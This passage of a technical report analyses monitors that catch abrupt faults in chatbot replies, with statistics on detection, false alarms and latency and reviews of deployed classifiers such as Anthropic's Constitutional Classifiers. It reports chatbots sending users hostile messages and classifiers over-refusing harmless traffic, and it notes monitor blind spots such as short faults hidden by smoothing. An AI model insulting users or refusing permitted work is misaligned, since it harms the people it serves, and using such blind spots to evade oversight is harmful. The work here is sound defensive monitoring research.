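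| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model that has the wrong stock count can reason from it without contradicting itself and give the same wrong answer every time, so an alarm for falling stability would not go off.

#### What the detectors caught

Şenol applied five standard detectors: CUSUM, an exponentially weighted moving average, Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN. The detectors ran on the average of each measure over the last 20 turns. Şenol set their thresholds on the stationary dialogues, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a scheduled change. No signal qualified as an early warning, which also required raising an alarm before accuracy did, keeping false alarms under control, and doing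 both across models.

With the full history, the stationary dialogues collapsed too, so the detectors had no healthy period to learn from. When accuracy was the measure, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target. The other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

The summary removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. CUSUM on accuracy then detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. For Llama, a simple threshold on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues with changes, but also in 6 of the 12 stationary ones. For Gemma, the counts were 16 and 3. ADWIN never raised an alarm because of a programming error, and correcting the error did not change any conclusions.

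Averaging caused some of the problem. The monitor needed 20 turns to form its first average and then skipped the next 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried CUSUM on the raw values. In simulations, it caught a lasting shift of 0.3 within three turns in 45% of cases, and a shift of 0.5 nearly every time, while the original monitor caught none that quickly. But on the real dialogues, coherence still detected only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 changes for the three models, usually later than accuracy did.

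#### How much one conversation can reveal

Şenol also calculated how large a drop in accuracy one conversation can reveal. Each answer is simply right or wrong, so an average over *W* turns in *m* pooled dialogues varies a good deal by chance. To detect a drop with 80% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the drop must be at least

(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √(*mW*),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. Starting from 80% accuracy with *W* = 20, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one dialogue, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for 18. Allowing for repeated checks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises these to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. The detectors themselves did somewhat worse in simulation. With a single dialogue, they reached 80% detection only for drops of about 0.5, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3.

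The thresholds are also uncertain because there are only 12 stationary dialogues. Even if none of them sets off an alarm, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

The study did not test abrupt single-turn shifts. Its scheduled changes lasted at least 33 turns and altered the difficulty of the questions rather than the model's language or attitude. A hostile reply differs from the replies around it far more than a wrong stock count does, so the poor detection rates are weak evidence that a detector would miss a hostile reply. The collapse may also be milder in current models. Şenol had to leave out Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it.

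The finding about pooling is useful for serving faults, which affect many conversations at once. Suppose a monitor normally flags about 50 of every 10,000 replies, with a standard deviation of 7. If a fault garbled another 50 replies and the monitor caught 40 of them, the number of flags would rise by more than five standard deviations. An operator could therefore apply a single-turn threshold to every reply and run CUSUM on the overall flag rate.

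### Combining coherence, register and stance

The scores for coherence, register and stance come in different units, so a monitor has to put them on a common scale before combining them. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows one way to do this. It adds up six signals with fixed weights, including entropy and repeated phrases, and compares the total with reference totals from the same position in other outputs:

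*q* = (1 + number of reference totals at least as high) / (1 + number of reference totals).

A monitor could calculate *q* separately for each score, so that a *q* of 0.01 would mean the same for all three. Comparing scores from similar positions in replies also works well for the gain in predictability, which is naturally lower late in a long reply.

One way to combine the scores is to average them and apply a single threshold. The benefit depends on how often the scores are wrong together. Suppose that each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 2 higher for bad replies. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, averaging the three raises the separation from 2 to 2√(3 / (1 + 2ρ)) standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall would be:

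| Scores used | Separation | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| One score | 2.00 | 37% |
| Three, ρ = 0 | 3.46 | 87% |
| Three, ρ = 0.5 | 2.45 | 55% |
| Three, ρ = 0.9 | 2.07 | 40% |

The three scores are likely to be highly correlated because the same legitimate requests falsely raise all of them. A villain's speech requested in the middle of homework help departs from the earlier topic, register and stance at once, and so does a serious reply to a student in crisis. When all three scores are high, the monitor may be counting one piece of evidence three times. Using the same language model to compute all three would also introduce that model's errors into each score.

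Averaging the scores also makes a fault harder to detect when it shows up in only one of them. Yuanbao's "Can't you debug it yourself?" stays on topic, so it should mainly raise the stance score. If that score rises by 4 standard deviations and the other two, uncorrelated with it, stay normal, a threshold on the average catches 49% of such replies at a 1% false positive rate. Giving each score its own threshold, with a false positive rate of one third of 1%, catches about 90%. The total false positive rate then stays at or below 1%, however the scores are correlated. Similarly, in the study of AI graders, Li found that a test pooling all topics missed a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic could detect it.

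The accuracy of real detectors also varies with the kind of text. In *HoloAegis*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an embedding-based detector and sent only borderline cases to WildGuard, a safety classifier built on a language model. They measured AUC, the probability that a random bad text scores higher than a random good one.

| Test | Embeddings | WildGuard | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
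| Toxic prompts | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with dangerous ones | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone only where they were equally good. A monitor would therefore need different weights for fiction, homework and code, and labelled examples of each to set those weights.

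### Short conversations as a baseline

Comparing a reply with the conversation so far works poorly when there are few earlier turns. *HoloAegis* and WildGuard don't need this history, but measures of register and topic often do. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) used a dialogue's first two turns as the baseline and measured how far later turns were from it. The average distance was 0.70 (standard deviation 0.17) for normal turns and 0.88 (standard deviation 0.10) for out-of-place turns that the researchers had inserted. The AUC was 0.83, but if both groups are normally distributed, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch only about 19% of the inserted turns.

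The threshold also has to allow for error in the baseline. If a monitor estimates both the average and the standard deviation from *n* earlier turns, a new turn has to differ from that average by

*c* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

estimated standard deviations, where *c* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 1% false positive rate, that is 8.0 standard deviations after three turns and 2.6 after twenty, assuming independent, normally distributed scores. A monitor that used 2.6 from the start would raise false alarms on about 8% of normal fourth turns.

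Şenol's CUSUM on raw values used the first 30 turns as its reference. The student's conversation with Gemini went wrong after about 20 turns, before such a monitor would have started checking for shifts. A threshold set from other people's conversations doesn't require this wait.

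## What a false positive costs, and what to do with a flagged reply

A monitor's acceptable false positive rate depends on how rare abrupt shifts are and what the software does with a flagged reply.

Suppose that 1 reply in 100,000 is anomalous and that the monitor's recall is 90%. Ten million replies then include 100 anomalous ones, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Nearly all the other replies are normal, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms:

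| False positive rate | False alarms | False alarms per catch | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 56 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 1 | 50% |

For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*].

When the base rate *b* is small, half the alarms are correct only if the false positive rate *F* is about *bR*, where *R* is the recall, which puts *F* slightly below the base rate. In the test of contradictions, GPT-5's false positive rate was 8%, almost 9,000 times the required rate of about 0.0009%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 normal replies without a false alarm.

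### How rare abrupt shifts are

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and no company appears to have published the true rate. News reports of incidents can't supply it, because they don't include the number of replies that went well.

The closest evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model checked final replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One of these, using web search as a calculator, occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, list the categories OpenAI tracks, which include harassment, hate and self-harm, but not garbled text, the wrong language or a sudden change of tone. The harassment rate would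 not measure abrupt shifts either, since it could include abusive text that users had asked for.

Events this rare are also hard to count. Sheahan and Carroll point out that the true rate has to be about 3 in 100,000 for a sample of 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of containing even one case. OpenAI puts the limit of its own method at about 1 in 200,000 messages, only half the rate assumed here. A grader that wrongly flagged just 0.01% of normal replies would also inflate the count, reporting about 11 cases per 100,000 when the true number was 1.

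A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% would have a precision of about 15% if the base rate were 1 in 10,000, and about 0.2% if it were 1 in a million. The base rate can also change within hours and differ between platforms. One of the three bugs that affected Claude in 2025 sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to InfoQ (2025), it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, while Anthropic put the share on Google's cloud platform below 0.0004%. Not every misrouted request produced an abrupt shift. If a fault corrupted 1% of replies, the same monitor's precision would rise from 1.8% to about 95%.

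### When an alarm is worth raising

Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is anomalous, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a normal reply and C_FN the cost of delivering an anomalous one. Acting on the reply has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and delivering it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

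*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The rule assumes that the action prevents all the harm. If the action works only a fraction *e* of the time, *e* × C_FN replaces C_FN and the threshold rises.

The table applies the rule to four actions. The harm values are invented, with a short extra wait counted as 1 and delivering a hostile reply as 10,000. The last column shows how many times more common the score must be among anomalous replies than among normal ones to justify each action, if 1 in 100,000 replies is anomalous.

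| Action | Cost of a false positive | Minimum *p* | Evidence needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generate another reply | 1 | 0.01% | 10 times |
| Have a stronger model write the reply | 3 | 0.03% | 30 times |
| Withhold the reply and show a stock message | 100 | 1% | 1,000 times |
| End the conversation | 1,000 | 9% | 10,000 times |

If a monitor outputs only whether a reply is flagged, *p* for a flagged reply is the monitor's precision. At a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 0.09%, which is high enough to justify either kind of rewriting but not withholding. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% raises precision to 1.8%, enough to justify withholding the reply but not ending the conversation. An operator can therefore set several thresholds on one score, with a more drastic action at each stricter threshold.

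How much harm a miss does also depends on the fault. A stray Thai character in an English answer might annoy the reader no more than a short wait would. In that case, C_FP and C_FN are equal, and regenerating makes sense only if *p* is above 50%. A script check can often reach that level in a conversation entirely in English, but a general coherence score rarely could.

Logging an alarm without acting on it does nothing for the user who receives the reply, so it is useful for finding faults that affect many people. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend. If a reviewer spends a minute on each alarm, 5,000 false alarms take 83 hours and 100,000 take almost 1,700. Reviewing conversations also intrudes on users' privacy, a problem that counting alarms avoids.

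### Why regeneration is cheap, and when it fails

Regenerating a normal reply usually produces another normal reply. The user waits a little longer and never learns of the false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1%, the operator pays for about 1% more replies.

Regeneration is less useful against persistent faults in the serving software. Anthropic described the routing bug in Claude as "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Retrying on different hardware would avoid that problem.

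The software also needs a limit on retries. Suppose every candidate reply is garbled and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. If the software keeps trying until a reply passes, it will eventually deliver a garbled one, with a 34% chance of doing so within four attempts. After one or two failures, the software should switch to another server or model, or withhold the reply.

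Regenerating flagged replies also does harm when the conversation called for the shift. Suppose that when the student mentions during a homework session that she wants to die, 95% of the model's candidate replies respond to this and 5% carry on with the essay. A poor monitor flags 80% of the replies that respond to her and only 1% of those that carry on. If the software regenerates until a reply passes, the share that ignores her rises from 5% to about 21%. Nobody would notice this from the delivered replies, since each looks like ordinary homework help. The same selection would make a villain's speech blander when a user had requested one.

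If two candidate replies make the same unexpected shift, the conversation may have called for it, or the fault may be persistent. Generating a candidate on separate hardware helps to distinguish these cases, because a serving fault is unlikely to occur in both places. This would not help if the model itself tends to produce the fault.

Sending flagged replies to a stronger model can reduce false alarms before anything changes for the user. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a first classifier that uses little compute passes only suspicious replies to a second that uses more. Suppose the first has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the second confirms 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. If 100 of 10 million replies are anomalous, the two together catch about 90 of them. False alarms fall from about 100,000 to 5,000, and the stronger model checks only about 1% of replies.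 Real cascades may do worse, because the second classifier may wrongly flag the same replies as the first, such as a villain's speech.

The stronger model can also write a replacement, as in the system that Ghassel and colleagues built around their 8-billion-parameter breakdown monitor. This costs more than having the first model try again, but it is more likely to help when that model's weakness caused the fault.

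### SpecGuard and TurnGate

Two recent systems are designed to stop a reply before delivery. Both screen for conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous help over several turns, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would detect gibberish or insults, and their designs are more relevant here.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds each candidate reply in a private buffer. Fixed text-matching rules reduce the exchange to 15 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user asked for instructions and whether the reply is an effective refusal. Ten further rules define forbidden combinations of these facts, some within one exchange and some across two consecutive ones. If none of these combinations occurs, the software releases the reply. Otherwise it withholds the reply and passes on the alarm, with the rule and passages that triggered it, for blocking, replacement or human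 review. Seeing why the alarm went off should help reviewers dismiss false alarms faster.

Every SpecGuard rule requires evidence in the reply itself, so a worrying message from the user alone cannot trigger an alarm. A monitor of abrupt shifts could use the same logic for exceptions, such as cancelling an alarm about an insult when the user has asked for a villain. SpecGuard also leaves withheld replies out of its record of the conversation, and a monitor with a moving baseline should do the same.

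In three test sets, SpecGuard raised false alarms in 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6% of the negative conversations. The conversations averaged about five exchanges, so that is roughly 0.6 to 2.3% per reply, if alarms are independent and the negative conversations are of average length. At those rates, 10 million replies would produce 60,000 to 230,000 false alarms. The test conversations came from safety tests, so conversations about homework or recipes should trigger far fewer.

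*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a language model with 4 billion parameters that receives the conversation and a candidate reply, then passes or blocks the reply. During training, the model loses reward for blocking a harmless conversation, for passing the first reply that would complete dangerous help, and for blocking before that reply. The penalty for blocking too early can shrink as the block gets closer to the right turn. In the paper's tests, a block replaces the reply with a refusal and ends the conversation.

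TurnGate cut off 16.6% of the harmless conversations. The harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, because they used the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. In one about the sociology of drug trafficking, TurnGate passed every turn, while three other monitors each blocked a different turn. In the harmful conversations, TurnGate blocked at exactly the right turn 41.4% of the time, too early 40.9% of the time, and too late or never 17.7% of the time.

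A low false positive rate alone is a poor reason to choose a monitor. Llama Guard passed 99.8% of the harmless conversations but also 99.8% of the harmful ones. False positive rates also change with the subject. Shen and colleagues found that TurnGate blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry conversations when it was trained on chemistry, but 26.1% when it was trained on cybersecurity. An operator who measures false positives on one type of traffic can therefore badly underestimate them on another.

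Ending the conversation is hard to justify even when the abrupt shift is real. In the incidents at Google and Tencent, the user would have lost the whole conversation because of the chatbot's mistake.

### Holding the reply or checking it as it appears

When the software holds a whole reply for checking instead of showing it as it is written, most of the added wait is the time the chatbot takes to write it.

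Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, offer a compromise. Their software collects the model's output in chunks of about one sentence. While the model writes the next chunk, a small classifier checks everything written so far, and the user sees only chunks that have passed. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. The average reply in their tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks. At a writing speed of 40 tokens per second, these figures imply the following times, measured from when the model starts to write:

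| Method | First words appear | Reply complete | Text seen before an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Display live, check at the end | Almost at once | 4.00 s | The whole reply |
| Hold the whole reply, then check | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | None |
| Stop writing during each check | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | Earlier chunks |
| Check each chunk while writing the next | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | Earlier chunks |

The last method adds only the time of the final check, as long as the classifier checks a chunk faster than the model writes one. At 320 tokens per second, the classifier is no longer faster, and Yu and colleagues estimate a total delay of 102.5 milliseconds. They calculated the delays by replaying stored replies, so a busy live system might be slower.

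Holding replies until they are complete can delay users more than false alarms do. For 10 million replies like these, holding delays the first words by a total of about 10,000 hours compared with checking in chunks. Needlessly regenerating 100,000 of them would add about 110 hours.

Checking in chunks has a different drawback when the fault comes late, as it did in Grok 4.5's reply: the user has already read the normal paragraphs. The software could keep those paragraphs and have the model rewrite only the rest. But if the new ending contradicts them, the user will see a contradiction that the monitor caused.

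Repeated checks also give a normal reply more chances to trigger an alarm. Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15%. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. The test sets contain many replies about dangerous subjects, so the false positive rate on ordinary chat should be lower. Even a rate a hundred times lower, 0.07%, would mean about 80 false alarms for each correct detection at the assumed base rate.

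Checking every token would stop a bad reply sooner. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token when one data-centre chip checks 64 replies at once, but that is the chip's time divided among the 64 replies. Each token waits 23.7 milliseconds for its result, so the classifier can keep up with about 42 tokens per second in each reply. If the chatbot writes faster, the operator must either slow the display to the classifier's pace or let some unchecked text through. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures the risk of unchecked text getting through by dividing the time for a check by the time the model takes to write a token. If the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token reaches the user. If it is between 1 and 2, about one extra token gets out, which would do little harm for most abrupt shifts.

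Other systems check whole messages in about a tenth of a second or less. *Protect* (2025) reports that its text classifier takes a median of 65 milliseconds to give a label. The classifier writes its explanation afterward, so the user does not have to wait for it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of checks. Its classifier writes a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses stored calculations for the part of the prompt that never changes. The system also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit, which would work poorly for a monitor of abrupt shifts because they can come late in a long conversation. SpecGuard needs no graphics chip and averages 13.8 milliseconds per exchange with four processes running in parallel, so a single exchange would take about 55 milliseconds.

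These times are short enough for the checks themselves to be practical. Comparing a reply with twenty earlier turns or asking a large model to reason about it takes longer, which is another reason to use those checks only on replies that a faster check has flagged.

### Who gets the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 1% of replies go to people who mix languages. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of those replies and 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall rate is about 0.1%, but this 1% of traffic accounts for about half the false alarms. Someone in that group who gets 20 replies a day would have about one false alarm a day.

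*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews content moderation research that found gaps of this kind. In some studies, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. In one of these, annotators labelled fewer such tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the training labels. In another study, a classifier scored the accounts of some prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists because it treated playful insults as real ones. Sabadin and colleagues argue that such classifiers respond to how a message looks rather than what it does.

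*Not Safe for All* (2026) found similar gaps in filters for image generators. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard American English. Another method, SLD, blocked under 1% and showed almost no gap, so the gap is avoidable.

These studies tested text that people wrote, whereas a monitor scores the chatbot's replies. The bias would carry over most directly when a chatbot adopts the user's dialect or switches between languages as the user does. If the monitor's baseline comes mainly from standard English, those replies will look like breaks in register. Using a baseline from the same conversation should help, though not in the first few turns.

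Training data can create the problem even without any difference in tone. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it assigned a probability close to 1 that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers fixed this by including both harmful and harmless examples in each language. For the same reason, a monitor trained on English replies with stray Thai characters would also need many good Thai replies in its training data.

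An operator who compares only false positive rates can overlook a group that the system serves badly. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the systems were worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. A system that rarely flags anything in a language has few false positives there but gives its speakers little protection, so the operator also needs to measure recall separately for each group.

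For fiction and role play, the concern about false positives is based more on how the scores work than on measured rates. A user who asks the chatbot to play a villain can get false alarms in reply after reply. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each in-character reply, only about 8% of 50-reply stories would finish without a false alarm. Regenerating flagged replies would interrupt the story less than withholding them, but it could gradually make the villain polite.

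A similarity score could also wrongly flag good replies to people in distress. A user with psychosis may write disorganised messages, and a clear, calm reply may have little in common with them. The scores may also work differently for different groups. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, a review, describes research in which automated measures of speech varied with patients' education, income and race. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* found that the link between one measure of semantic distance and the severity of some symptoms differed between white patients and others, though it found no such difference for disordered thinking. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* (Just, Haegert and colleagues, 2020) aimed in part to reduce bias in automated coherence analysis. This research concerns patients' speech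 rather than chatbots' replies, so it gives a reason to test a monitor on conversations with people in distress, but only limited evidence of how the monitor would perform.

Both kinds of error do more harm when a user is in crisis. A hostile reply could push someone towards suicide, and withholding a good one could leave them without a crisis line. Because both harms grow, the threshold for withholding may hardly change, but a gentler action becomes more useful. The software could ask a stronger model to check the reply before withholding it, and any stock message it shows should include the crisis line.

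## What deployed output classifiers show

Several companies already run classifiers on their chatbots' replies, mostly to stop the chatbots from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. These classifiers can score a reply and cut it off before the user has read all of it, as a monitor for abrupt shifts could, but they detect different faults. Companies also publish much more about how their classifiers work than about how often they are wrong.

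### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case. They defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. That version starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training then writes requests and replies for every category in the constitution, and other programs translate and paraphrase them. Anthropic thus gets a large labelled training set without waiting for real cases.

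The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that produces a number at every token. The number is the estimated probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, given the tokens so far. If it exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply. Each training example has a single label for the whole reply, and training lowers

loss = −Σ log *P*(correct label | first *t* tokens),

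where the sum runs over every position *t* (a second term, left out here, keeps the classifier good at predicting text). The classifier therefore learns to recognise a harmful reply as early as it can.

The software also has to stop a reply in time once the classifier flags it. During the tests, an implementation error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Gemini's hostile message to the student in Michigan was about 60 words long, so the same error could have let the whole message reach him after it was flagged.

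The early prototype had a very high false positive rate, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because Sharma and colleagues had prioritized resistance to jailbreaks. They then added many more categories of harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. A version with these changes refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. This version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

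### Judging a reply together with the request

The first version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. This is a weakness because the meaning of a reply often depends on the request. For example, "Add the second one slowly, a few drops at a time" is good advice for making mayonnaise but could be dangerous in answer to a question about explosives.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the old design's two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half the rate.

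This result is weaker evidence for the value of context than it looks. If the two designs were equally robust, the new one would still have done this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old design's reply classifier, so size may explain some of the improvement. But refusals on live traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%, so the extra robustness did not come from refusing more.

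Context should matter even more for abrupt shifts, most of which are faults only in relation to the conversation.

### The January 2026 system

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade that works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes, a linear probe computes a score for each token from the model's activations.
2. The software smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens.
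3. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The software combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe's score for token *t* is

*z*ₜ = **w** · **h**ₜ + *c*,

where **h**ₜ is the list of activations at that token, taken from every layer of the model, and training sets **w** and *c*. The calculation resembles finding a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, except that the direction **w** comes from examples labelled harmful or harmless. It is also very cheap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

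#### Smoothing over tokens

In training, the smoothed score is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

In deployment, an exponentially weighted moving average replaces the average over a 16-token window, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens. With either average, one token with an extremely high score cannot stop a reply on its own. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

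Smoothing suits dangerous instructions, which usually take many sentences, but it would hide some abrupt shifts. Suppose normal tokens score −4, faulty ones score 4 and the alarm threshold is 0. One stray Thai character raises the 16-token average only to −3.5, and the average reaches 0 only after eight faulty tokens in a row. Gemini's message would easily trigger the alarm, but "Get lost" is too short. Alongside the smoothed score, a monitor would need to check single tokens, for example for an unexpected script.

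A second change to the training is more useful for abrupt shifts. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful, the loss above pushes the classifier towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at each token by

*g*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all positions *k* in the reply. A position with a smoothed score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening barely affects the training. The Grok 4.5 output that broke down after four normal paragraphs has the same structure. With this weighting, someone could label the whole output as faulty without teaching the probe that the first four paragraphs were bad.

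#### Refusal rates

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic but does not act on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

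| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute. It also appears the most robust, but that ranking is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 queries. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, which includes the old design's rate of 18.7. The final system's refusal rate is higher than those of the two systems above it in the table, although the systems guarded different Claude models and so faced different traffic.

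Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. Both baselines are for a design with separate classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of queries refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the design, which covered all four kinds of weapon. The 32% is the fairer measure of the new design's improvement because the same team built and measured both systems.

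### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate mixes correct alarms with false ones. For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

flag rate = *bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*.

That is one equation with three unknowns, so very different systems can have the same flag rate. In each of these invented cases, a classifier flags 5,000 of 10 million replies, or 0.05%:

| Harmful replies | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
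|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,910 | 1.8% | 90% |

The false alarm rate can't exceed the flag rate, so even if all 5,000 flags were wrong, only 0.05% of all replies would be false alarms. This is the rate that matters most to a user with an ordinary question.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates would be nearly equal only if very few of the flagged queries were dangerous. Checking this would require labeling a sample of the flagged queries, and neither document reports any such labeling.

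The jailbreak tests measure how hard it is for determined people to defeat the system, so they too leave its recall unknown, meaning the share of harmful replies in normal traffic that it catches. Detecting abrupt shifts is easier in one respect, because a server fault does not adapt to the monitor as an attacker does.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a safety report published in March 2026, describes a fast first classifier that decides only whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second, reasoning model classifies the reply using a written list of threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The description gives no false positive rate, but the card says the system will probably flag some valuable uses. OpenAI therefore offers a programme that gives verified security workers more access.

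Sorting by topic keeps the first stage simple, but it works only when the harm is tied to particular topics. An insult can appear in a conversation about code, ageing or New Year greetings, so the first stage of a coherence monitor would have to check for odd replies directly, as the probe in Anthropic's cascade checks for signs of harm.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further monitoring that the company has since added. It introduced classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6, and another set of classifiers now checks the reasoning and actions of the more powerful GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised behaviour. When one of these pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before it continues. The company warns that legitimate work will sometimes be stopped, including work unrelated to security, but does not say how often. Asking the user is sensible when a model is about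 to delete a file, but it would fail for a hostile reply because the user would have to read the insult to review it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all external use in which the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". A plain conversation about homework involves no tools, so that description would not cover it.

### Google's probes for Gemini

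Google has published error rates for probes of the kind Anthropic uses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes score only the user's prompt, so they are not output classifiers, but both have to find a short bad passage in a long text.

Some of the test prompts were enormous, with over 900,000 tokens on average. The results depended heavily on how a probe combined the scores of individual tokens:

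| Method of combining scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
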